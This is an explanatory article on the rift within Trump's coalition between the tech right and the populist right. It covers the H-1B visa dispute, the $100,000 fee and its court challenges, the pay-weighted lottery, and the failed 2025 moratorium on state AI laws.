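# The tech right and the populist right: H-1B visas, state AI laws and the Musk–Trump break

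## The two factions and what each wanted from Trump

Donald Trump won the US presidential election of November 2024 with two groups of supporters who had little history together. Technology founders and investors, now commonly called the tech right, wanted light regulation, fast development of artificial intelligence (AI) and a steady supply of skilled foreign workers. The populist right, the nationalist wing of Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, wanted less immigration and distrusted large technology companies. By July 2025, members of the two groups had clashed over H-1B visas, the temporary permits on which American employers hire foreign specialists, and over a failed attempt in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Trump and Elon Musk, the richest of the new supporters, had also publicly broken with each other. The factions' members and demands were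 only roughly settled, though commentators usually assume otherwise when they cite these three conflicts as proof that the coalition could not stay together.

### The tech right

The name "tech right" comes from *Understanding the Tech Right*, a 2023 newsletter post by the political commentator Richard Hanania, who was describing a movement he liked. He defined it as sharing the right's acceptance of inequality and the left's openness to change. It is mostly libertarian on economics but supports public spending on science and technology, an exception Hanania attributed partly to enthusiasm for big projects and partly to self-interest. He wrote that it also differs from other conservatives on immigration. He called immigration restriction a kind of right-wing affirmative action, because it favors Americans over everyone else in the world under the pretense that doing so has no downside.

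Five people matter most here. Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. Peter Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. David Sacks, a PayPal colleague of Thiel's who became a venture capitalist, was Trump's White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Vivek Ramaswamy made a fortune in biotechnology and ran against Trump for the 2024 Republican nomination.

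Members of the tech right came to Trump at different times. Thiel spoke at the 2016 Republican convention, when Andreessen and Sacks were backing Hillary Clinton, according to Fortune (2024). In 2023 Hanania still listed Musk and Sacks among the main supporters of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida. They were also unrepresentative of Silicon Valley, which had sent 70 to 80 percent of its donations to Democrats since the turn of the millennium, according to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025). During the 2024 campaign The New York Review of Books counted only about a dozen high-ranking figures besides Musk who had declared their support for Trump. But they had money, and a June 2024 fundraiser at Sacks's San Francisco home brought in $12 million at $300,000 a plate.

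Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz explained their reasons in detail in a July 2024 podcast, and many of them were complaints about the Biden administration. The Securities and Exchange Commission had sued the crypto exchanges Coinbase and Binance on the theory that many crypto tokens are unregistered securities, which would make much of the existing crypto business illegal. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and investors in small AI companies feared that such duties would grow until only large companies could meet them. The Federal Trade Commission under Lina Khan was contesting acquisitions by big technology companies, and start-up investors often get their money out by selling to such companies. Biden also proposed a 25 percent minimum tax on households worth more than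 $100 million. The tax would have counted unrealized gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold, so a founder could owe tax on a company's rise in value without having received any cash.

These four policies may explain only part of the rightward turn. In January 2026, The Argument accepted them as an explanation for Andreessen and Horowitz but also described an undercurrent of "techno-populism" that was likely to last longer. Hanania's post mentioned none of the four, and traced the turn instead to covid lockdowns, disorder in San Francisco and progressive politics in universities and the press. The policies probably explain why the money came in 2024 better than why sympathies had changed. On crypto, at least, Trump acquired a financial interest of his own. The journalist George Packer, whose reporting NPR summarized, put the growth in Trump's crypto wealth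 since 2024 at $7.5 billion or more.

People also use the label "tech right" loosely. The technology writer Jasmine Sun observed at jasmi.news that many of the most ardent defenders of skilled immigration would more likely call themselves Democrats or independents, and that left-wing commentators called them "tech right" because they were founders. The investor Balaji Srinivasan, whom Hanania had named as a member, thought the term might soon be out of date. The Illiberalism Studies Program quoted his remark that technologists to the right of the Democrats could become "the internationalist left of the Republicans".

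### The populist right

The populists had an older claim on Trump than the tech right did. Steve Bannon ran the news site Breitbart, served as chief strategist in Trump's first White House and now hosts the podcast *War Room*. Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, published *The Tyranny of Big Tech* in 2021. Mike Davis, a lawyer and Trump ally, founded the Article III Project, which campaigns for conservative judges. He has long pressed for antitrust action against Google and similar companies. Twitter banned Laura Loomer, an activist and online influencer, in 2018 and restored her account after Musk bought the company.

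Their case against the technology companies rested largely on disputes over speech. Twitter and Facebook suspended Trump after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and Republicans spent the following years accusing the platforms of working with the Biden administration to silence conservatives. The populists also objected to the companies' size, and later raised several complaints about AI. Bannon's objection to Musk is partly religious. He believes that the technologists want to merge human beings with machines, and he told an interviewer that Musk's ideology "is taking us back a millennium to feudalism", according to New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism*. He also called the tech executives who had moved into the party "lefties". Hawley similarly attacked a "post-humanist agenda" at the National Conservatism Conference in September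 2025, according to UnHerd (2025).

The populist right's objection to immigration extends to legal and well-paid immigrants. Populists argue that employers bring in foreign engineers to avoid hiring or training Americans at American wages. By 2026 this complaint had begun to merge with the one about AI. At a debate in Dallas that September, the populist speaker Joe Allen called the data center an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" (Smith, 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*). Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and a donor to Trump's 2024 campaign, was on the other side.

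The populists wanted Trump to carry out deportations, cut visas, impose tariffs and be prepared to restrain the companies. Many also wanted him to leave Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and Social Security alone, which set them against Musk, who had called Social Security a Ponzi scheme.

### Common ground and conflict

In 2023, Hanania called the relation between populists and the tech right "something of a marriage of convenience". Both opposed institutions they called "woke", meaning committed to progressive politics on race and gender, but he wrote that "in the end decisions about how to govern have to be made".

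| Issue | Tech right | Populist right | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Woke" institutions | Diversity programs override merit | Progressive elites attack family, faith and nation | Agree |
| Federal bureaucracy | Slow, wasteful, hostile to new products | A "deep state" that obstructs Trump | Agree, except on benefits |
| Content moderation | Censorship | Censorship of conservatives | Agree |
| Immigration | Admit talented people from anywhere | Cut legal immigration as well as illegal | Conflict |
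| Jobs | AI will create new businesses and new work | AI and visas take Americans' jobs | Conflict |
| Corporate power | Leave founders free to build | Restrain or break up Big Tech | Conflict |
| State regulation of AI | One light federal rule should override state laws | States must be free to protect their residents | Conflict |
| Children's safety | Better products, such as AI tutors, will help families | The law should limit minors' access to chatbots | Conflict |

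The two factions agree on things to abolish, but their agreement weakens when someone stands to lose from it. Early in 2025 Bannon was calling for deeper cuts to the government while warning his listeners that "a lot of MAGA is on Medicaid". The UnPopulist's hostile essay *Will the Deep Fracture Between Tech Oligarchs and White Working Class Nativists* argues that the factions have a deeper affinity, because both see life as a contest that the superior ought to win. The technologists think the contest is between individuals, while the nationalists think it is between peoples. If so, the shared belief also produces the quarrel over visas, because the technologists would see an outstanding engineer from India as a winner and the nationalists would see an outsider.

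The first large joint project was the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created by executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Despite its name, DOGE was a cost-cutting team inside the executive branch. Musk led it until May 2025. Trump had also picked Ramaswamy as co-leader, but he left before it began work. DOGE put technology workers into federal agencies to cut staff, contracts and spending, which suited both the founders, who were impatient with red tape, and conservatives who had long wanted a smaller state.

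The other undertaking was the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill. It extended his first-term tax cuts, reduced Medicaid spending and funded more immigration enforcement. The version the House passed in May also included the moratorium, a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but Trump signed the bill without it on July 4.

Republicans passed the bill through budget reconciliation, a Senate procedure that needs only a simple majority, whereas most legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A senator can have a provision struck from a reconciliation bill if it has no real effect on the budget, so anyone who wanted to use the bill to set AI policy had to tie that policy to federal money.

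JD Vance, the vice president, belongs to both camps. He once worked for one of Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel funded much of the outside campaign that helped him win his Senate seat in 2022. Vance also calls himself a postliberal, meaning he thinks that individual liberty and free markets have worn down family and community, and that government should promote a common good. In March 2025 he told technology investors at the American Dynamism Summit that the two commitments were compatible. Farrell, in *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith*, took the repeated denials of a tension as excellent evidence that it was urgent. Populists have also noticed Vance's ties to the tech right. Chronicles' *MAGA’s Transhumanist Tension* calls Andreessen "a close ally of Vance" while attacking Andreessen for mocking the pope's remarks on AI. Sacks and Davis clashed over state AI laws in Vance's office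 in November 2025. The NonZero Newsletter expects the division to become more apparent over the next few years and says it could hurt Vance's chances of winning the 2028 Republican presidential nomination.

### Boyle, Ehrett and Nicastro on the coalition

Katherine Boyle, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made the most ambitious case that the two sides belong together. In a speech in Washington on February 24, 2025, she argued that the state is the family's main enemy and has been winning for decades. Technology companies could side with the state, as she thought the big platforms had done during the pandemic, or with the family, which she saw as the most decentralized authority. In practice, siding with the family would mean more work from home, cheaper education and online culture that favors having children.

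Ari Schulman, the editor of the journal The New Atlantis, raised an obvious objection when he spoke with Boyle on stage. For fifteen years, social conservatives had mostly blamed technology companies, not the state, for the family's troubles. The New Atlantis' *Look at what technologists do, not what they say* reproduces the exchange. Boyle replied that critics worried too much about digital products and too little about biological ones, which come from the biotech industry and not from Silicon Valley. This is the weakest part of her case. Hanania describes the tech right as placing its hopes for the birth rate in IVF and in products that let parents choose their children's traits, so the people Boyle was speaking for are among the enthusiasts for what she told conservatives to fear. A reply in The New Atlantis called her contrast between family and state "an artful dodge". The Nerd Reich's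 *Tech Elites vs. Government*, a much angrier critique, adds that the main opposition to working from home comes from employers, Musk prominent among them.

By the summer of 2026, John Ehrett was calling the alliance's collapse "inevitable" in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, published in The New Atlantis. He argues that conservatism rests on what the economist Thomas Sowell called a constrained vision of the person, in which human beings are finite and born into a particular family and place, and technology's purpose follows from those limits. Silicon Valley treats limits as obstacles. In his view, the disagreement did little harm while the industry was enthusiastic about virtual worlds and blockchains, which never remade society, but AI threatens the skills, learning and jobs through which people become who they are. Ehrett recalls asking an investor what sort of small businesses AI would create.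 After a pause, the investor named replacements for call centers.

"Collapse" is too strong a word. Ehrett himself says the tension between expansion and restraint has run through American conservatism for generations, so it cannot alone explain a break within a year. Farrell points to the "fusionism" of the magazine National Review, which joined free-marketeers to traditionalists and held for decades despite similar strains, and City Journal treats the balance of liberty and order as what has defined the American right. Ehrett's evidence doesn't show a collapse either. Wider access to abortion pills, the spread of online gambling and the federal campaign against state AI rules are defeats for social conservatives within a coalition, and they may stay in it even if they keep losing. He also writes about religious and social conservatives, who overlap with the populists but are not the same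 group, and he says little about the visas and wages that matter so much to Bannon.

In *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, Nicastro (2026) divides the right into three camps instead of two. His Skeptics, who include Hawley, DeSantis and Utah governor Spencer Cox, come from the religious and populist right and want safeguards such as limits on minors' use of chatbots. INODS UNVEIL's Japanese digest of the essay, *保守系オピニオン誌が分析した「AIで三つに分裂した右派」*, describes the other two camps. Techno-optimists such as Sacks and Andreessen are the smallest camp but have the most money and the most influence on the administration. Most Republican lawmakers are moderates, who favor growth and dislike regulation but will accept small concessions, such as making data centers pay for their own electricity. On this view, two minorities are competing for a majority with no strong convictions about AI, and Nicastro thinks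 the optimists are ahead because the Skeptics have no positive program. This division can explain better than a two-faction one how nearly every Republican senator could vote against the moratorium in July 2025 without having joined the populists.

The scheme's large middle camp is also its weak point. The only moderate named is Ted Cruz, a senator from Texas, and Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* groups him with Musk, Andreessen and Thiel. DeSantis, a Skeptic in 2026, was the tech right's candidate three years earlier. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) divides the field more finely, into six groups across both parties, including the tech right and the MAGA populists. But these schemes sort people by their views on AI, which are a poor guide to a politician's views on H-1B visas or the budget bill that set Musk against Trump.

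## The H-1B visa fight, from December 2024

The first open quarrel between the tech right and the populist right started after Trump named Sriram Krishnan as a White House adviser on AI policy on December 22, 2024, four weeks before taking office. Krishnan was born in India and had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The quarrel had little to do with AI. Within days, Trump's supporters were fighting over whether American companies should hire engineers from abroad.

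### How the visa works

An American employer must petition for an H-1B visa on behalf of a particular foreign worker, who cannot apply alone. The job must be a "specialty occupation", which normally requires at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field. The employer must promise to pay the prevailing wage for that job in that area or the wage it pays its own comparable staff, whichever is higher. The visa lasts up to three years, and the employer can usually extend it to six. Workers may change jobs only if the new employer files its own petition, and those who lose a job generally have 60 days to find an employer that will file one.

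Congress caps most new H-1B visas at 65,000 a year, with another 20,000 for holders of advanced degrees from US universities (Maurer 2026, *USCIS Completes H-1B Lottery*). Universities and nonprofit or government research organizations can hire outside the cap. Extensions and changes of employer don't normally count against it.

Employers want far more visas than the cap allows, so US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles the petitions, holds a lottery each March. For fiscal year 2026 it selected 120,141 of 343,981 eligible registrations, or about 35 percent. The year before, it selected 135,137 of 470,342, or about 29 percent. The agency draws more names than there are visas because some employers never file the full petition and officials reject some of those filed. People with American advanced degrees have better odds because those who miss out in the main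 draw enter a second one for an extra 20,000 places. Until 2026 the lottery took no account of pay, so a junior programmer at an outsourcing company had the same chance as an AI researcher earning several times as much.

### The quarrel of December 2024

Laura Loomer attacked Krishnan's appointment on December 23, citing a November post in which he supported removing "country caps" on green cards, the permits for permanent residence. No single nationality can normally receive more than 7 percent of the employment-based green cards issued in a year, so Indian engineers on H-1Bs can wait decades for one. The argument shifted from green cards to H-1Bs as it spread. Loomer later wrote of "third world invaders from India", and a wave of abuse against Krishnan and Indians in general followed on X.

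David Sacks replied that Krishnan wanted to remove the limits by country and keep selection by skill. He also pointed out that Krishnan had been an American citizen for a decade and would have no say over immigration. On December 25, Musk widened the quarrel beyond one adviser by writing that the United States had far too few excellent, motivated engineers. He compared the country to a professional sports team that recruits the best players wherever they come from.

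On December 26, Vivek Ramaswamy made the visa's defenders much easier for the populists to attack. He argued in a long post that technology companies hired foreign-born engineers partly because American culture had "venerated mediocrity over excellence", and complained that it celebrated the prom queen over the math olympiad champion. The defenders had mostly been praising immigrants until then, but Ramaswamy was criticizing the upbringing of the people who had just voted for Trump. Nikki Haley, a former Republican governor and the daughter of Indian immigrants, answered that there was nothing wrong with American workers or American culture.

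Loomer and several other critics of the visa soon complained that X had removed their verification badges or cut off their income from the site. They accused Musk of censorship, the same charge that conservatives had made against Twitter's previous owners. Musk said that accounts lost reach when many credible users blocked or muted them. The public could not verify either claim, but the episode hurt his standing among people who had admired him chiefly for restoring free speech to the platform.

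On December 27 Musk told one critic, with obscenities, that he would "go to war on this issue". He said the H-1B was the reason he and many of the people who built SpaceX and Tesla were in America. Trump sided with him the next day, telling the New York Post that he had always liked the visas and had used them at his own properties. Those properties have mostly used other visas, for seasonal hotel and farm workers, so Trump may have been confusing the programs. His first administration had tightened the H-1B rules and, in 2020, suspended the entry of many new H-1B workers.

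Musk made a large concession the same weekend. He called the program broken and proposed significantly raising the minimum salary and adding a yearly charge for each visa, so that hiring from abroad would cost more than hiring at home. He thereby accepted the populists' complaint that some employers used the H-1B to save money, and his remedy was close to the one Trump adopted nine months later.

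Steve Bannon used his podcast, *War Room*, to call the whole H-1B program a scam and demand its abolition. In January 2025 he told the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* that Musk was "a truly evil guy" and that he would have Musk "run out of here by Inauguration Day". Musk instead attended the inauguration as the incoming head of DOGE. By then Bannon's campaign had moved beyond visas to whether a billionaire with no history in the movement should have so much influence over the president.

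### Scarce talent or cheap labor

Supporters of the visa argue that exceptional engineers are rare and that companies grow around them. If an American company cannot hire one, they say, it may drop the project or do the work abroad, and the Americans who would have worked with that engineer lose out too. Opponents argue that most H-1B workers are competent but ordinary, and that employers like them because they can be paid less and find it hard to leave. A worker who needs the employer's sponsorship for both the visa and a green card has little leverage to ask for a raise.

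Comparing companies that use the visa with companies that don't cannot isolate the visa's effects, because growing companies apply for more visas. Researchers can instead compare companies that won the visa lottery with companies that lost. Both groups wanted the workers and chance decided who got them, so later differences between the groups should come from the visas.

Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen studied the H-1B lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007 in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2022). In those years the government took petitions in order of arrival and drew lots only among those that came in on the last day before the cap was full. The economists matched the roughly 3,000 firms in these draws, which had applied for some 7,200 visas, to tax records and patents. Winning an extra visa raised a firm's total employment modestly at most, so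 the new worker largely replaced someone the firm would otherwise have employed. They found no significant effect on patents, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate gains. They also found some evidence that average pay fell and profits rose, as the cheap-labor argument predicts.

*The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (2024), by Parag Mahajan and four co-authors, reached a more favorable result using the April 2007 lottery. Employers had filed more than 120,000 petitions in the first two days, so the lottery decided nearly the whole year's allocation under the main cap. The paper tracks the firms in Census Bureau records that link employers to their workers. Firms that won more visas hired more college-educated immigrants, grew larger and were more likely to survive. On net they did not employ fewer college-educated Americans, although some groups of existing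 employees did worse than others. The gains were largest in small, productive firms that relied heavily on skilled workers.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Doran and his colleagues measured the displacement of all other workers, including other immigrants, while Mahajan and his colleagues looked separately at workers born in the United States. The earlier lotteries also covered only employers who filed on the last day, who may have needed the visa less urgently. But the studies do disagree about whether winning firms grow. Both use lotteries from almost twenty years ago, and neither can show what happened to workers at competing firms or to wages across an industry.

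This evidence fully supports neither faction. Musk's picture of irreplaceable talent is hard to reconcile with the lack of additional patents, and abolishing the program, as Bannon wants, would sacrifice the growth that Mahajan and his colleagues found. If the benefits depend so much on which firm gets the visa, the old system's biggest flaw was handing out visas at random.

### The $100,000 fee and the weighted lottery

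Trump spoke favorably of the H-1B program in December 2024, but on September 19, 2025, he signed Proclamation 10973, which barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employer had paid $100,000. The restriction took effect two days later and was to last 12 months. In language similar to Bannon's, the official text, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal Register, 2025), described the program as "deliberately exploited to replace, rather than supplement, American workers".

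The fee covered fewer hires than it first appeared to. It applied only to petitions filed after it took effect, and the State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* confirmed that officials had revoked no existing visas. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the fee generally fell on new workers who had to collect a visa at a consulate abroad. Employers could usually avoid it when hiring foreign students who had just graduated from American universities, because the students could change status without leaving the country. Outsourcing companies bringing in staff from India could not avoid it this way. The homeland security secretary could also grant exceptions in the national interest.

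In November 2025 Trump again echoed the tech right's case for H-1B visas, though the fee stayed in place. The Fox News host Laura Ingraham, who wanted fewer H-1Bs, told him in an interview that the country had plenty of talented people. "No, you don't," he replied, saying that a company couldn't take people off an unemployment line and put them to work making missiles. Populists were furious, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, announced a bill to end the program.

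In December 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes USCIS, finished a second change, replacing the equal-odds lottery with one weighted by pay. The Labor Department sorts wages for each occupation and area into four levels, running roughly from entry-level to fully experienced. A Level I registration now enters the draw once, a Level II registration twice, a Level III three times and a Level IV four times, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

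Suppose that 100,000 people register for 35,000 places in a single pool, divided among the wage levels as follows.

| Wage level | Registrations | Entries each | Chance in the old lottery | Chance in the weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 30,000 | 1 | 35% | 19% |
| II | 40,000 | 2 | 35% | 35% |
| III | 20,000 | 3 | 35% | 47% |
| IV | 10,000 | 4 | 35% | 58% |

There are 210,000 entries for 35,000 places, and each entry has about a 19.3 percent chance of success. Someone at Level IV loses only if all four entries fail, which has a probability of 0.807 to the fourth power, or about 42 percent. That leaves about a 58 percent chance of winning, which is about three times the chance with one entry rather than four, because a person can win only once. In this example, people at Level I drop from 30 percent of the winners to about 17 percent.

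The system favors workers who are paid more than others in the same occupation and area, which is not quite the same as favoring talent. An experienced accountant in a small city can be at Level IV while earning less than a new software engineer at Level I in San Francisco. The system also works against recent graduates, whom start-ups often want, unless the employer pays them well above the usual starting salary.

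Employers used the new lottery for the first time in March 2026, for jobs starting that October. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) collects the figures that the administration published in September to show that its changes were working. Registrations by large outsourcing companies fell by 92 percent, from 24,946 to 2,055. The share of registrations from people with American advanced degrees rose from 45.1 to 66.1 percent. Employers had paid the $100,000 fee on just over 700 approved petitions, a total of about $70 million.

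The collapse in outsourcing is too large to dismiss, but the fee and the new lottery arrived in the same season, so their effects cannot be separated using these numbers. The administration also announced a 97 percent fall in visa applications at consulates between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2027, but that figure is hard to interpret because fiscal 2027 had not yet begun.

It is also too early to tell whether American workers have benefited. The first workers chosen by the weighted lottery could not start until October 2026, and even a complete halt to 85,000 visas would be hard to detect in national statistics. Unemployment among recent graduates barely changed between September 2025 and June 2026, from 5.8 to 5.7 percent, and Legal 500 notes that underemployment rose slightly.

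### The fee in court

The main question in the lawsuits was whether the president's power to restrict entry allows him to charge for it. The proclamation relies on sections 212(f) and 215(a) of the Immigration and Nationality Act. Section 212(f) allows the president to suspend or restrict the entry of foreigners when he finds that it would harm the country. The government argued that if he could bar H-1B workers entirely, he could also admit them on condition of a payment. Its opponents answered that such a payment is a tax, and that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress.

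The government won the first ruling in December 2025, when Judge Beryl Howell in Washington decided against the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, and held that the president had the authority to impose the fee. The Chamber and the Association of American Universities appealed, and the appeals court for the District of Columbia agreed to hear the case quickly, according to ImmigrationUSA's *H-1B Fee Lawsuit Appeal Granted*.

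Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston took the opposite view on June 8, 2026, in a case brought by 20 states. He found that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorized and vacated the policy in full. Employers got only a few days' relief, because Sorokin paused his order after the government appealed in *State of California v. Mullin* (No. 26-01699 in the First Circuit). He did so to let the government ask the higher court for a longer stay, the immigration law firm Fragomen (2026) reported.

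On July 24, the First Circuit refused to pause Sorokin's order, which then took effect nationwide. The judges found that Congress must clearly delegate any power to impose such a charge and that the immigration statute does not. Democratic presidents appointed all three judges (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). But party does not explain the whole dispute, since Barack Obama appointed both Howell and Sorokin. The refusal meant that the judges thought the government unlikely to win, but it was not a final judgment, and the two sides were due to finish their written arguments on October 16.

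A second ruling against the fee came from a federal judge in California around September 30. According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*, the judge vacated the policies implementing the fee because the agencies had broken the rulemaking requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally include letting the public comment.

DHS had already started on a replacement that might survive both objections. Its proposed rule, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published on August 25, would add $103,265 to the cost of every petition under the cap. The rule relies on section 286(m) of the immigration statute, which does allow the government to set fees that recover the cost of processing applications, and DHS gave the public 30 days to comment. At 85,000 petitions a year, the fee would raise about $8.8 billion.

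The new fee would burden technology companies much more than the old one because it would apply to foreign graduates of American universities, whom the proclamation had usually spared. Universities and research organizations outside the cap would still pay nothing.

The proposed fee's legal weakness is how the money would be spent. Part of it would go to immigration courts, visa processing at consulates and the enforcement of labor standards, according to IANS's *US proposes $103,265 fee for H-1B visas* (2026). A USCIS spokesperson defended the fee as a way to recover costs that taxpayers would otherwise bear. But a court could well ask why an employer filing one petition should pay for so much of the system. Bloomberg News' *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026) raised the same doubt about the department's power.

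On September 18, 2026, Trump extended the proclamation behind the $100,000 fee by a year, through September 21, 2027, in the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026). The extension did not lift Sorokin's order, so the fee was still blocked at the end of September. The government could not collect the $103,265 fee either, because it was still a proposal.

He signed another order the same day, telling agencies to look harder at H-1B employers that lay off Americans in similar jobs. In the White House's *Enhancing Program Integrity and Interagency Coordination* (2026), he claimed that H-1B workers earn at least $9,000 less than comparable Americans. He also compared the hundreds of thousands of visas that technology employers had requested with the 800,000 to 1.3 million workers they had laid off since 2022. These industry-wide totals don't show that the companies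 laying off workers were replacing them with H-1B workers in the same kinds of jobs. Stuart Anderson, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, treated the order and the renewed fee as further restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners.

### What each faction got

The populists won most of the policy fight, but they did not get the number of visas reduced. Nine months after Trump praised the H-1B, his government was describing the program in the populists' terms, and it kept adding restrictions even as judges struck them down. Employers still filled the whole cap for fiscal 2027, and Wolfsdorf's *H-1B Cap Reached* notes that USCIS did not need a second draw. Only Congress can lower the cap or abolish the program, and it has done neither. So far, the restrictions have changed who gets the visas more than how many people get them.

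The tech right lost the argument over how easy hiring from abroad should be, but it kept the program, and the changes hurt its members less than they hurt outsourcing companies. Musk had himself proposed higher pay and an extra charge in December 2024. In a podcast interview in November 2025, he blamed outsourcing companies for gaming the system and said that shutting down the program would be a serious mistake. A large company can pay the $100,000 fee for an engineer it badly wants, but a start-up may not be able to, so the fee is awkward for investors who say they speak for small companies.

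The limited relief employers got came from outside the coalition. The states that defeated the fee in court in Boston all had Democratic attorneys general, and the Chamber of Commerce and the universities brought the case in Washington. The proposed $103,265 fee would be a harder test of the tech right's influence, because it would remove the exemption that had protected much of the tech right's hiring.

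## The moratorium on state AI laws and the 99–1 vote

Technology companies had the support of the White House and the Republican leaders of both chambers when the fight over state AI laws began, but the Senate voted against them 99 to 1. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a moratorium on such laws in 2024, and House Republicans put one into the One Big Beautiful Bill in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 state laws that the federal moratorium would have preempted, or overridden, from bans on deepfakes to rules for driverless cars.

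### From a flat ban to a condition on federal money

The House bill would have flatly barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", in wording quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The ban also covered "automated decision systems", a term broad enough to include some ordinary statistical software. Shortly before the House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22, Republicans limited the ban to systems in interstate commerce and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

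Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects musicians and other performers against unauthorized AI imitations of their voices and likenesses. The House text would probably have stopped the state from enforcing the law against AI companies for ten years, except perhaps for its criminal penalties. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected before the House voted.

The flat ban had no real effect on the budget, so the Senate's reconciliation rules did not allow it. Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, turned it into a condition on federal money. He first proposed to deny states that regulated AI access to a $42 billion program for extending broadband internet, then narrowed the condition to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to The Star's *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025). He also renamed the moratorium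 a "temporary pause". The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, allowed the revised provision because individual parts of the section now had a small budgetary effect, Axios (2025) reported.

Senators then argued about how much money a state would risk. Cruz's committee said the pause was voluntary and bound only states that took some of the $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that all $42.45 billion was at stake. According to her memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, the federal government had committed $317 million to Utah, for example, but the state had not yet passed any of it on to the companies that would build the networks. Cantwell argued that Utah could not do so until it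 promised to stop enforcing its AI laws, one of which requires businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, concluded in *The AI Moratorium* that a state which took any of the new money and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could lose its entire broadband grant. A state that refused the new money would be safer, but if the Commerce Department took back its grant for some other reason, such as wasteful spending, the state would have to accept the moratorium to get the money again. Bullock and Arnold also thought private companies could probably sue to stop a participating state from enforcing its laws.

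Tennessee, then, had to choose between a share of the new fund, about $10 million for the average state, and keeping the ELVIS Act without worry. If Cruz was right that refusal carried no risk, California and any other state that valued its AI laws could have turned the money down. The pause would have helped the companies much only if the critics were at least partly right that refusal was risky.

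On June 29 Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the pause to five years and let states keep enforcing several kinds of law, including laws on child safety and on a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But these laws were exempt only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that Tennessee's ELVIS Act would probably fail that test, because it almost exclusively targets AI and nearly all of its cost falls on AI companies. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal on the grounds that it only named some of the general laws the pause already spared. Even if that were right, Tennessee would have had to argue in court that a law written about AI was a general one.

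| Version | Length | Who had to comply | Effect on Tennessee's ELVIS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Ten years | Every state | Mostly unenforceable against AI companies |
| Cruz's rewrite, June 2025 | Ten years | States that took the new money; in Cantwell's view, every state with a broadband grant | Enforceable if Tennessee refused the money, though perhaps at some risk to its grant |
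| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 29 | Five years | As in Cruz's rewrite | Exempt on its face, but probably caught by the burden clause |

### The two sides

David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's main technology advisers, supported the moratorium, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters mainly argued that companies could not follow a patchwork of state rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told Cruz at a hearing in May that he found it very difficult to imagine complying with 50 sets of regulation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, said the moratorium would help small companies most because they have the fewest lawyers. Supporters also argued that delay in the United States would give China the lead in AI, and that Congress should regulate AI because it crosses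 state lines.

A patchwork of state laws does burden companies, particularly one that trains a single model and offers it everywhere. But that is a better argument for a national rule than for no rule. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told the House that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI individually, but the European Union had by then passed a detailed AI law. The moratorium would have blocked state regulation without putting a federal law in its place.

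Blackburn made that objection on the Senate floor, saying that Congress had failed for years to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes, while the states had passed them. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), she wrote that the states were preventing the big technology companies from exploiting "children, creators, and conservatives". Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued the maker of a chatbot over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products with impunity. Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters union, called it "a disaster for communities and working people", according to The Dallas Express.

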